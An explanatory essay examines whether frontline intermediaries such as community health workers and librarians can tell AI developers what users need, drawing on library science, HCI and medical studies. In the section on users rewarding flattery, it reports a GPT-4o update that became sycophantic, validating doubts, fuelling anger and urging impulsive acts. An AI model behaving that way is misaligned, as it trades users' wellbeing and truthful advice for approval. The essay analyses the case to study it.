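# Frontline intermediaries as a source of ground truth about what users need from AI

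## Who are frontline intermediaries, and what must an AI system be told?

A frontline intermediary is a person who passes information or services to other people as part of a job or recognised role. Examples include community health workers, librarians, caseworkers, interpreters and farm advisers. To decide what a good answer looks like, companies that build AI systems usually ask either the people who will use the system or specialists such as physicians and lawyers. Intermediaries are a less obvious source, but they hear questions before anyone has rephrased them and often see what people do with the answers. It is unclear whether this makes them better at describing helpful and harmless AI behaviour, and much of the evidence is indirect.

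Suppose a woman in India asks a health chatbot, "I have low BP. Can I fast for Shivratri?" BP is blood pressure, and Shivratri is a Hindu festival that many people keep with a day of fasting. The question comes from *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025). Hamna, Bhat and colleagues wrote it after interviews with civil-society groups, as a sample query for Samiksha, their set of Indian health test questions. The three reactions to it that follow are invented.

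A physician would want to know how low the woman's blood pressure is, what medicines she takes, whether she is pregnant and whether she has fainted before. For the physician, a good answer gets those facts first and then tells the woman clearly at what point to stop fasting.

A community health worker from the same village might start from what she knows about the families there. "Fasting" means fruit and milk in one house and no water at all in the next. She also knows that the woman will probably spend the day cooking for everybody else, and that the mother-in-law will have an opinion about the fast. To her, a good answer is short enough to repeat on a doorstep and describes a way of fasting that the family would still accept.

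The woman herself has more or less decided to fast. She wants to get through the day without fainting and would rather not get a lecture.

One answer could only partly satisfy all three, because the physician's questions would lengthen a reply that the health worker wants kept short. The civil-society groups that Hamna and colleagues interviewed asked for some of each: a chatbot should first ask for missing details, be reassuring without being prescriptive, and take the user's family into account.

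### Three roles, and people who hold two of them

The end user is the person whose need the answer is meant to serve, even if someone else operates the AI system. If the health worker types the fasting question on her own phone, the end user is still the woman who wants to fast. A domain expert is someone with advanced training in the subject of the answer, such as a physician, a lawyer or an agronomist.

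Community health workers are the intermediaries most studied in research on AI. They are local people with short training who give basic care and advice and refer patients to clinics. In India, the main group is the Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). ASHAs connect households with the public health system, as *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes, and their work covers maternal and child health, vaccination drives and health education. Other intermediaries work in richer countries and inside large institutions. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) studied health navigators, who help patients with limited English get care. The navigators wanted technology that would complement their work, not replace it. The study also warned that asking them to check an AI system's output for errors would add work for people who already have too much.

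Many people fit two of these categories. A nurse has clinical training and also explains to patients what the doctor meant. A peer supporter, who helps others through an illness or crisis the supporter has also experienced, is an intermediary with an end user's experience. The role can also change with the tool. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) is about AI roleplay that lets health workers in rural India practise difficult conversations. The health worker is the end user in this case because the AI's answers are meant to help her.

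A health worker who asks a question on a patient's behalf also has needs of her own. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* reviews earlier research that found health workers valued AI output because it lent authority to their advice, even when they could not follow the system's explanation. That is a good reason for a health worker to like an answer, but it is not the patient's reason, so health workers' judgments of answers will reflect a mix of their own needs and their patients'.

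### Intermediated use in Bangalore and Detroit

Computer designers long assumed that a device had one user, who owned it and could operate it. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, began to question this assumption when they worked in places where it was plainly false. The standard reference is *Intermediated technology use in developing communities* (Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues, 2010), an ethnography of two slums in Bangalore.

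Sambasivan's dissertation, *Production of Use* (2012), describes the fieldwork in more detail. She spent 110 hours with 22 domestic workers. Eight of the women owned a phone, compared with 18 of their husbands, and many could not read the menus on the devices they had. They used technology anyway, through other people, and Sambasivan and colleagues sorted this use into three kinds.

- In *surrogate usage*, the person who wants something never touches the device. Sharanya, who worked for a local non-governmental organisation, looked up medical websites when women asked her about reproductive problems that she could not advise on. She printed the pages and read them aloud.
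- In *proximate enabling*, the helper puts the request into the device and the other person uses the result. Sushila, who had never been to school, got her employer to find her daughter's number in the phone and dial it. Sushila did the talking.
- In *proximate translation*, the person can work the device but cannot make sense of what comes out of it. When Mythili's phone beeped, she pressed the right button, could not read the message, and shouted for her twelve-year-old daughter. The message was a notice that she had five rupees of credit left.

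A health worker who types the fasting question into a chatbot and then explains the reply at the woman's door is doing surrogate usage. She learns things the developer doesn't know by turning the need into a query and the output back into speech, but either step can lose information. Sambasivan reported that information was lost on the way back, more of it by phone or word of mouth than on a printout. People also chose what to reveal, and to whom. Shankaramma, aged 65, would let her daughter or grandson, but not her neighbour, dial her calls to relatives, because the neighbour might overhear and spread rumours. Helpers are likely to know least about what people need on the subjects people keep from them.

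This work is limited as evidence about frontline intermediaries. Most of the helpers in Bangalore were relatives, neighbours and friends, and only a few, like Sharanya, helped as part of a recognised role. The ethnography also described how help passed between people without checking a helper's account of a need against that of the person being helped.

A more recent study got closer to that by asking both sides. *Community intermediary strategies and tactics to close digital divides* (Antonio, Stone and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in Detroit with nine community intermediaries, whom a local nonprofit was training to help with everyday technology, and 30 people who had received help. It distinguishes formal intermediaries, such as paid library staff, from semi-formal ones, such as trained volunteers, and informal ones, such as family and friends. People moved between giving and receiving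 help. For example, someone who had just learned to use Zoom would teach the next person.

Part of the helpers' job was to work out what the person needed. Someone who does not know the name of a toolbar cannot report that it has vanished, so "You have to figure out what they're talking about", one helper said. Librarians have a formal version of this conversation, called the reference interview. The people they helped were grateful, but several thought their helpers had forgotten what it was like to be a beginner. "Don't tell me it's easy," one of them said. Others had wanted to learn how to do the task but got a quick fix, done too fast to follow. So even helpers who came from the same community and tried hard to understand the need sometimes misunderstood it without realizing, although the person they were helping could tell. We cannot tell from the interviews how often this happened,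 because the researchers did not measure how well any helper's understanding matched what the person wanted.

### How developers tell a model what to do

A specification is any statement of how an AI system should behave, such as a document in plain English or a spreadsheet of thumbs-up ratings. Developers combine several forms, and an intermediary could in principle contribute to each.

The most visible form is a set of written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document directly in training. Fortune (2026) explained that the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own answers, so the company does not depend on human feedback alone. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI,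 October 2026) announced a version that groups the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

Principles this general have to cover everything from computer code to grief, so somebody still has to work out what they imply for a woman with low blood pressure. They can also leave the position of an intermediary's client a little unclear. The Anthropic document uses "principals" for the people on whose behalf Claude acts, chiefly the businesses that build on the model and the users who talk to it. Claude is mostly meant to help these principals, and it should consider third parties' interests without taking instructions from them. On a plain reading, a health worker who types the question is the user, and the woman who wants to fast is a third party.

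Example answers are more concrete. Someone writes or picks out a good reply to a question, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like it. This works well when a good reply is easy to recognise, but otherwise takes a lot of effort. Hamna and colleagues decided against writing example answers for Samiksha, partly because health answers need so much expert time and partly because questions like the one about fasting have no single correct reply.

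Preference ratings ask for less. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a scoring function, r, which gives every answer a number, and then trains the model towards answers that score highly. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

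With equal scores the chance is one half; if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The formula has no term for who the rater was, which matters if different groups want different things, as they may well. Civil-society staff told Hamna and colleagues that ASHAs tended to like concise chatbot answers, while patients and caregivers liked longer, more reassuring ones. This was the staff's impression, not a measured comparison, but if it is right, the preferences in a pool with equal numbers from each group could cancel out and teach the model nothing about length.

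A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. For the fasting question it might include "asks about medicines" and "suggests foods that the fast allows". The scorer can be a person or an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that scores the answers of AI systems. After training, test questions show whether it worked. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented a suite of tests for how closely models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A model can pass every test in a suite like that and still fail people whose needs the document doesn't cover.

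Ground truth is the judgements or facts that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. It can take the form of principles, rubrics or ratings, which draw on different abilities. Writing a principle requires generalising from cases, and writing a rubric requires stating what usually goes unsaid. Rating only requires noticing that one answer is worse. A health worker might be poor at drafting principles but very good at spotting the answer that would make a patient stop listening, and a study that tried only one form would not reveal this difference.

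### Three meanings of "what users need"

It is hard to judge whether intermediaries give better specifications without defining "better", which depends on what it means for a user to need something.

The simplest reading is that people need what they say they prefer. If the woman sees two answers about fasting, the better one is the one she picks, and a better specification produces answers that end users choose more often. On this reading an intermediary cannot do better than the end user, because the woman's own choice is the standard and the health worker can only predict it. The health worker's advantage would have to be reach, since she may be able to speak for people who never take part in a rating task because they cannot read, have no phone or do not trust the people running it.

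A more demanding reading is that people need what serves their interests by their own standards, including interests they did not think to mention. The woman might pick the answer that cheerfully tells her to go ahead, but one that also told her to keep drinking water could have served her better by her own standards, because she cares about being on her feet for the evening prayers. Similarly, in the Detroit complaint about quick fixes, the helper dealt with the request, but the person had wanted to learn. Askell and colleagues lean towards this reading. They ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires and final goals, unstated standards the user might not mention even if asked, the user's right to decide about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing.

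Here a better specification is one whose answers people would endorse once they knew the relevant facts or had lived with the result. An intermediary can contribute much more under this standard. A health worker who has seen dozens of women through the same fast may know what they tend to regret. But she also has more room to bring in her own idea of what a sensible woman ought to want, and a rating taken on the spot will not detect this. To check, a researcher would have to inform the woman properly and ask again, or go back to her after the festival.

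Finally, "what users need" can mean whatever improves outcomes that someone else can check, such as fewer women fainting or more of them reaching a clinic in time. A better specification is then one that produces better results in a trial, whatever anyone thought of the answers. Physicians have the strongest claim to know how a day without water affects a person with low blood pressure. Health workers have a reasonable claim to know whether anyone will follow the advice, and even medically perfect advice won't prevent fainting if families don't act on it. But an answer can improve outcomes and still fail to meet users' needs in the other two senses. A chatbot that told every woman with low blood pressure to skip the fast might well prevent some collapses, but many of those women would call it a bad answer, both before and after the festival.

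## What do intermediaries learn that users and experts may miss?

The woman who wants to fast knows her own life best, and a physician knows more about blood pressure than she does. A health worker can tell a developer something these two could not only if her job has taught her things that neither of them has had the chance to learn. The usual argument is that people's questions leave out much of what they need, and that someone who answers questions all day hears the rest. Over hundreds of cases, she learns which needs are common, sees why good advice goes unused, and sometimes finds out what happened in the end. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

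### How a need turns into a question

Librarians noticed long before chatbots that people seldom begin by asking for what they want. The classic account is by Robert Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*. Taylor taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians, who serve demanding clients such as engineers and company researchers, and he described four levels of need:

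- Q1, the *visceral* need, which may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction that the person could not put into words.
- Q2, the *conscious* need, a rambling description in the person's head.
- Q3, the *formalized* need, a clear statement of the question.
- Q4, the *compromised* need, which is the question as the person actually puts it to the library, recast to fit what they think the library can deliver.

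In one of Taylor's examples, somebody asked a librarian whether there was a place called P, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Taylor gives only the beginning and the end, so the steps between are invented here. An engineer is uneasy because cables keep failing at one overseas site (Q1). He suspects that something is chewing them, though the new insulation could be at fault, and he vaguely remembers a colleague mentioning a trial somewhere (Q2). If pressed, he could ask which repellents stop rats from gnawing cable and how long they last outdoors (Q3). But he thinks of a library as a place to consult atlases, so he asks the librarian whether P exists (Q4). If the librarian only confirms that it does, the answer is correct but doesn't help him.

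In a reference interview, a skilled librarian works back from Q4 to Q3, and perhaps to Q2, before searching. Taylor found that librarians listened for five kinds of information, which he called filters: what the subject was, why the person was asking, who the person was (including how much they already knew), how the request fitted the way the library organised its files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. He thought the filter for motive was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. Asking the engineer "why do you need to find P?" would probably have uncovered most of what the librarian needed to know.

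The fasting question looks like a Q4 too. It was phrased as a yes-or-no question, which suits a chatbot, but the woman wanted to know how to get through the day.

Some of Taylor's material is less flattering to intermediaries. One librarian described a senior researcher who came to the desk on behalf of a vice president but did not know why the vice president wanted the information, so the librarian had to guess. A health worker who types a patient's question into a chatbot may likewise be unable to explain why the patient is asking. Another librarian told Taylor that "we redefine the problem to match the search strategy", which can easily mean replacing the person's need with one the library can meet.

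The four levels are also a theory that Taylor's interviews did not test. *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* (Pikas, 2007) points out that the levels came from an earlier article by Taylor, which credited them partly to someone else. Taylor did not say how he chose the librarians or analysed what they told him.

### How often questions mislead

Better evidence comes from *User revealment* (Nordlie, 1999), which compared 170 recorded conversations between librarians and visitors at a Norwegian public library with logs of people searching the Oslo public library's catalogue on their own. At the desk, visitors' opening questions were less specific than what they needed in at least 60% of cases. People at the terminal had the same trouble. One typed "polyclinic", then a misspelt "sexually transmitted diseases", then "AIDS", then a general word for sexuality, apparently hoping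 to find out how polyclinics treated AIDS. Searches by topic failed about 45% of the time at the terminal and less than 10% at the desk.

That gap probably overstates what the librarians contributed. The two groups were different people in different libraries, and Nordlie used a generous standard, counting a desk visit as a success if the visitor left with a document and seemed satisfied. The 60% may also be high, because he transcribed only conversations with some back-and-forth. Earlier studies of academic libraries reported that 20 to 25% of questions did not represent the real need. Both figures can be right, because being too general is a milder fault than asking for the wrong thing.

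People leave things out when they talk to AI systems as well. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search through many documents and write long reports. They took 203 conversations in which junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of them, the last wording included information missing from the first. The missing information included the scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of those 176 conversations, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from test questions, the agents' reports met fewer of the scoring criteria, although their citations did not get worse. The agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training and often didn't ask the user.

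The logs came from only three people, and Wen and colleagues selected conversations with rewording in them, so 176 out of 203 is not the rate for all questions. A bigger problem for the case for intermediaries is that the users supplied the missing details themselves, once a first answer showed them what they had left out. A developer could also use the librarian's method without hiring a librarian. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) uses the reference interview as a model for finding out what people want in their feeds. The case for intermediaries is stronger when people cannot try again, or could not tell from the answer what was missing.

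Not everyone who works at a desk finds out what the person asking actually needs, either. Halldorsson and Murfin (1977), in *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview*, sent investigators with scripted questions to two university libraries, one staffed by professional librarians and the other by nonprofessionals. For example, an investigator would ask for the philosophy books but really want a quotation from Aristotle. When the question was too broad, professionals probed further in 10 of 11 cases and nonprofessionals in 8 of 11. When the investigator asked for an unsuitable type of source, such as an almanac of literature, professionals probed in 9 of 10 cases and nonprofessionals in 5 of 10. The professionals almost routinely asked what the person wanted to look up, while the nonprofessionals tended to lead the way to the catalogue and look under "literature—almanacs".

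Training and workplace varied together here, so the difference might have come from the libraries rather than the training. The difference still matters for AI research, where the typical intermediary is a health worker with brief training who may hear thousands of compromised questions and answer them as asked.

### What a worker can learn from many cases

An end user mostly knows one case, her own. Nordlie's six librarians handled about 28 conversations each in five days of recording. If a share p of clients have some particular need, and each client is an independent draw, the chance of meeting it at least once in n cases is

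1 − (1 − p)^n

For a misunderstanding that affects 2% of clients, this gives 43% after 28 cases and more than 99% after 300. So a worker with a year's experience will probably have met many needs that a small panel of users would miss. (The people who come to a given worker are not a random sample, which can spoil the sum.)

An intermediary who has met a need may not know how common it is. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) discusses research on this problem. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate almost every time. Meehl attributed this partly to the professionals' habit of ignoring how common each outcome was when judging an individual case. Grove and colleagues later analyzed 136 such comparisons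 and found that formulas did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

These forecasts were about individuals, not about how often clients misunderstand something. Nordlie could have tested such estimates directly by asking the librarians how many opening questions they thought were misleading and comparing their guesses with his recordings, but he did no follow-up interviews. The forecasting research is still a reason to be careful with a statement like "most of my patients get this wrong". A developer can count questions in its chat logs more reliably than a health worker can remember them, but the logs hold mainly Q4s, and counting them will not reveal a need that nobody typed. A health worker may be more useful for telling the developer what to look for than for saying how often it occurs.

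### Why correct advice fails

Suppose the physician advises the woman to have a blood test before the festival. The advice is sound, but the laboratory is two bus rides away, the trip would cost a day's wages, the appointment slip is in English, and her mother-in-law decides who leaves the house this week. A health worker who visits might know all of this without asking, while the physician might record only that the patient did not attend.

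Medical researchers call this kind of mistake a contextual error, meaning a decision that goes wrong because the clinician overlooked the patient's circumstances. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* gives the example of a person with diabetes whose blood sugar is rising because the relative who looks after them has fallen ill. A doctor who knows only the biology may raise the dose. The article also reports that clinicians often underuse this kind of information.

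Experts do sometimes notice a person's circumstances. In the interviews for *On paper it was a surgical success*, medical specialists described 25 cases in which they had taken a patient's circumstances into account and 9 in which they realised only afterwards that they had missed them. What alerted them was usually something the patient said, most often an objection to the treatment. Because the specialists chose which cases to discuss, these numbers don't measure how often doctors miss a patient's circumstances, and they exclude the cases the specialists never recognised.

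Doctors can also get this information without an intermediary. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs program that used audio recordings of visits to give physicians regular reports on how often they asked about a warning sign and how often they adapted the care plan to what they learned. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* reports a randomized trial that used a questionnaire before the visit. Seven questions covered topics such as missed appointments, declined treatments and trouble getting supplies, and the answers appeared in the clinician's notes.

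There is decent evidence that experts miss the reasons why advice fails, but these projects got the reasons from patients and records. They did not test whether a community health worker would have known more. She plausibly would know more when patients are reluctant to put the reason on a form ("my mother-in-law won't allow it"), or when each family thinks the bus fare is its own problem and only someone who visits forty families can see that they all share it. But Sambasivan and colleagues saw in Bangalore that some people would rather tell almost anyone than a neighbour.

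### When experience teaches the wrong thing

How much a worker learns from all this depends on whether she finds out what happened next. Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition, although Klein had studied skilled intuition throughout his career, for example in fire commanders, and Kahneman had focused on experiments in which intuition went wrong. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick, clear feedback.

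Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, so the researchers took them through particular incidents and drew out a list of cues. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

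This is very strong evidence that people at the bedside can know something that the experts' textbooks lack. It also suggests that how we ask for this knowledge matters, because the nurses might well have produced very little if told to write down general principles for detecting infection.

The nurses had excellent feedback because a blood test soon showed whether they were right. Many intermediaries have nothing like it. An interpreter may not see the patient again after the appointment. A librarian usually sees the visitor take a book and say thank you, which is also how Nordlie measured success, but a polite visitor may do the same with the wrong book. Halldorsson and Murfin suspected that the nonprofessionals failed to probe partly because they never learned how often people asked for an unsuitable source.

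Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them himself. A health worker who always advises women against fasting could also learn the wrong lesson. When the women who follow her advice don't faint, she may conclude that it was necessary, although most of them might have been fine anyway.

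So how far to trust a health worker's judgement depends on the question. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some tasks and poor at others, which they think is normal. A health worker who lives nearby will hear by evening whether the woman kept the fast and whether she fainted, so after enough festivals the worker may be a good judge of which advice families follow. But she gets hardly any feedback on slow damage to health, or on the women who never come to her. Asking how sure she is won't show whether her judgement is good, because people feel confident in bad intuitions too. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman was convinced he could predict how officer candidates would do, and he stayed convinced after the statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

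### Sticky information

Even if the health worker has learned something true and useful, the developer still has to get it from her. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use there.

Von Hippel gives several reasons for stickiness. Some knowledge is tacit, like a swimmer's habit of never quite emptying the lungs. Sometimes there is too much information to pass on, and nobody can tell in advance which details will matter. One physicist remarked that a copy of a gravity-wave detector might fail because the original builder forgot to mention that his technician weighed down the glued parts with an issue of *Physical Review*. The recipient may also lack the background to use the information. Von Hippel cites Teece's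 study of 26 international technology transfers between cooperating parties, in which moving the know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of a project's cost, with an average of 19%.

Von Hippel argued that in product development, the user holds the information about the need and the manufacturer holds the information about possible solutions. When both kinds of information are "sticky", or hard to transfer, it can take less effort to send drafts back and forth than to gather all the information in one place. Tyre and von Hippel followed 27 factory machine breakdowns and found that engineers switched between the plant and their laboratory about twice per problem, and sometimes as many as seven times. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to bring sample answers to the health worker, change the model, and come back, since one long interview at the start would probably miss a lot.

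The theory gives only qualified support for relying on intermediaries, since von Hippel places knowledge of the need with users. Information that goes through a health worker has to be passed on twice, from the family to her and from her to the developer. But she has already gathered it from many families in the course of her job, so the developer doesn't have to repeat that work. Whether this makes up for the information lost along the way is an empirical question.

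### Direct contact and go-betweens in software projects

Software companies faced the same choice decades ago. In *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, Keil and Carmel (1995) compared how developers had learned what customers wanted. They visited 17 companies and collected data on 31 projects. They asked each manager to choose one project that had gone relatively well and one that had gone relatively badly, and to say which of 15 kinds of link to customers each had used. Some links were direct, such as interviews with users. Others ran through intermediaries, who stood between developers and customers, or through surrogates, whom the developers treated as if they were customers.

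Complete pairs of projects were available from 14 companies. In 11 of them, the more successful project had more links. The more successful projects averaged 5.4 links, and the less successful ones averaged 3.2. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had at most one direct link to customers. Keil and Carmel advised managers to rely less on go-betweens, who may not understand the need and can distort a message on purpose or by accident.

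The managers gave examples of this. One company designed a system for field staff by asking former field staff, some of whom had left the field three to five years earlier. An airline consulted only its international agents about software that its domestic agents would also use. The international agents were real users but did not represent all of them, so talking to users directly does not make up for a bad sample. A hotel chain took its requirements for a conference system from the outside consultant who had run previous conferences, and the result did not satisfy the customer. The employee who would use the system had attended most of the meetings, but she had never run a conference on her own and could not say what she needed.

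The study is a weak test of intermediaries. The companies were a convenience sample, and the managers picked the projects, decided what counted as success, and recalled the links when they already knew which project had failed. There is no matching count of direct links for the successful projects, which had more links of every sort. Keil and Carmel also did not compare a user's and an intermediary's versions of the same requirement to check which was right.

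Managers rated each link in their successful projects from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective). In software built for a single organisation, the in-house specialists who relayed users' needs to developers averaged 2.8, while interviews averaged 3.5. In packaged software, marketing and sales staff also averaged 2.8. The telephone support line was a large exception among the indirect links. It scored 4.3 across eight projects, the highest rating of any link for packaged software, while interviews with users scored 3.8.

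Support staff resemble frontline intermediaries far more than marketing staff do. They spend the day with people who are stuck, and they usually hear when a fix hasn't worked. Keil and Carmel offered two explanations for the high rating. Companies had invested heavily in these employees and trusted them, and at two firms support staff were in constant contact with the developers. The companies also mostly wanted to improve products that customers already had, and direct contact with customers may matter less for that. A health worker who has watched families use a chatbot for some months is in a similar position to support staff. But if the developer asks her to describe the ideal chatbot before one exists, she has no such experience to draw on, and her answer may be no better than the sales department's.

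## How reliable are ratings by end users and by experts?

End users and experts both miss important problems, and often different ones. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Intermediaries such as health workers might catch some of the problems that users and experts miss, but this evidence doesn't show that intermediaries would be better judges overall.

### When users reward flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it pleased people at the expense of what was true or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

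OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a careful answer to the fasting question scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs, while a cheerful "go ahead!" scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the two answers get

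careful: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

cheerful: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w

Training favors the careful answer when w is below 0.25. Above that, it pushes the model towards the cheerful answer for everyone, including women who would have preferred the careful one.

OpenAI also relied on users when it tested the update. The small group who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, although none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. This is only modest evidence in favor of experts, because the testers were experienced model designers, not physicians or psychologists, and they had not identified sycophancy as the problem either.

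We also can't tell how much of the damage the thumbs did, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. These views are compatible if complaints are more informative than approval, which seems plausible.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

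### Patients and clinicians on the same conversations

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by patients with ratings by clinicians. In this Google study, 802 American adults used one of two chatbots to prepare for a medical appointment. Both chatbots ran on the same model, but one had minimal instructions and the other led patients through a structured preparation. Immediately afterwards, patients reported how prepared and satisfied they felt. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know which chatbot had been used, scored 272 of the completed conversations for safety, appropriateness, comprehensiveness and fit with the patient's situation.

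Patients and clinicians both favoured the structured chatbot. Of the patients who used it, 74% felt prepared, against 57% of the other patients. The clinicians rated 67% of its conversations as comprehensive throughout, against 51% of the other conversations. But across individual conversations, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any patient rating and any clinician rating. They concluded that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality.

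The evidence for that conclusion is a little weaker than it sounds. Clinicians gave good safety marks to more than 90% of conversations with either chatbot, and a correlation is hard to find when ratings barely vary. Only one clinician read each conversation, and the test was for correlations above 0.3, so it could have missed weaker ones. The two groups also answered different questions, so a patient who feels ready for an appointment isn't contradicting a clinician who thinks the chatbot should have asked about medicines. A developer would have made the same choice between these two chatbots with either group's ratings, but might get quite different models by using each group's ratings of single answers as training data.

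Patients sometimes give lower ratings than experts do. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients and clinical evaluators rated a diagnostic chatbot on some of the same criteria. The evaluators tended to give higher marks, though most patients were also favourable.

The timing of a rating matters too. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that 84% of responding patients found a chatbot very helpful before a medical visit. Yet patients with access to it reported worse communication with their physician and lower satisfaction with the visit, while physicians thought these patients were better prepared and communicated more clearly. One possible reason is that the chatbot raised patients' expectations of what the physician would explain. A developer who collected only the helpfulness ratings would have missed the patients' lower satisfaction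 with the visit. However, few physicians took part, and the patients who answered the survey may not have been typical.

### Antibiotics for a cold

People sometimes prefer advice that physicians consider wrong. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed pairs of chatbot transcripts to people at a large institution in Bangalore, whose staff ranged from cleaners and drivers to researchers. Both chatbots in a pair made the same correct diagnosis, but only one then followed clinical guidelines. The other recommended treatments common in India that go against the guidelines: antibiotics for a cold, medicine to stop a toddler's diarrhoea, and an injection for a tension headache.

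Of the first 100 participants, 54 chose the over-prescribing chatbot for at least two of the three illnesses, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But preferences differed greatly by education. Among people who had not gone beyond grade 12, 72% chose the over-prescribing chatbot, compared with 36% of those with a degree. A developer could therefore have found a preference for or against that chatbot, depending on which users it recruited.

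Many participants did not count rest as treatment. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and then go home without a tablet. Only two people said they preferred the guideline-based chatbot because antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections.

Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the same guideline-based treatments with a short explanation added. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time 85% preferred the guideline-based chatbot. The illnesses were hypothetical and the study used a convenience sample, but the shift was large. It suggests that many people in the first group chose as they did because they didn't know a relevant fact.

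The result also points to a limit of expert ratings. The treatment was identical with and without the explanation, so a physician who rated only the treatment would have scored both versions the same and missed that the explanation made people accept it.

### What only the user knows

Even after the explanation, some participants wanted the medicine for reasons that had little to do with medical facts. One mentioned pressure to get back to work, and another said it was hard to think about waiting while in pain. These people may have understood the advice but had different priorities from the physicians who wrote it.

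This is the best argument for listening to users even when their medical beliefs are wrong. Suppose that fasting gives the woman with low blood pressure a chance p of fainting. Let V be how much keeping the fast is worth to her, and L how bad it would be for her to faint. If those are the only considerations, she should fast when

V > p × L

A physician is likely to have a better estimate of p, the chance that she faints, and a trial that measured outcomes could improve it. But a physician doesn't learn from medical training how bad missing the fast would be for her (V) or how bad fainting would be (L). If p is 5%, fasting is worth the risk to her as long as fainting would be less than 20 times as bad as missing the fast. A physician who tells her not to fast is assuming something about that ratio, perhaps without noticing.

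The woman's thumbs-up combines her guess about p, which may be badly wrong, with her own values, which she knows better than anyone. A developer would ideally correct her guess and keep her values. Whether a health worker can estimate those values any better than a physician can is a question about how accurately people judge for others.

### How far physicians agree: HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large test of medical answers built on physicians' judgement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations, some generated by AI and others produced by people probing for weaknesses. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, for a total of 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. For the fasting question,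 an answer might gain 7 points for asking about medicines and lose 8 for saying that fasting is safe for everybody. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets.

To check that judge, OpenAI had physicians mark some answers too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, each recording whether an answer met one of 34 widely used criteria. At least two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them.

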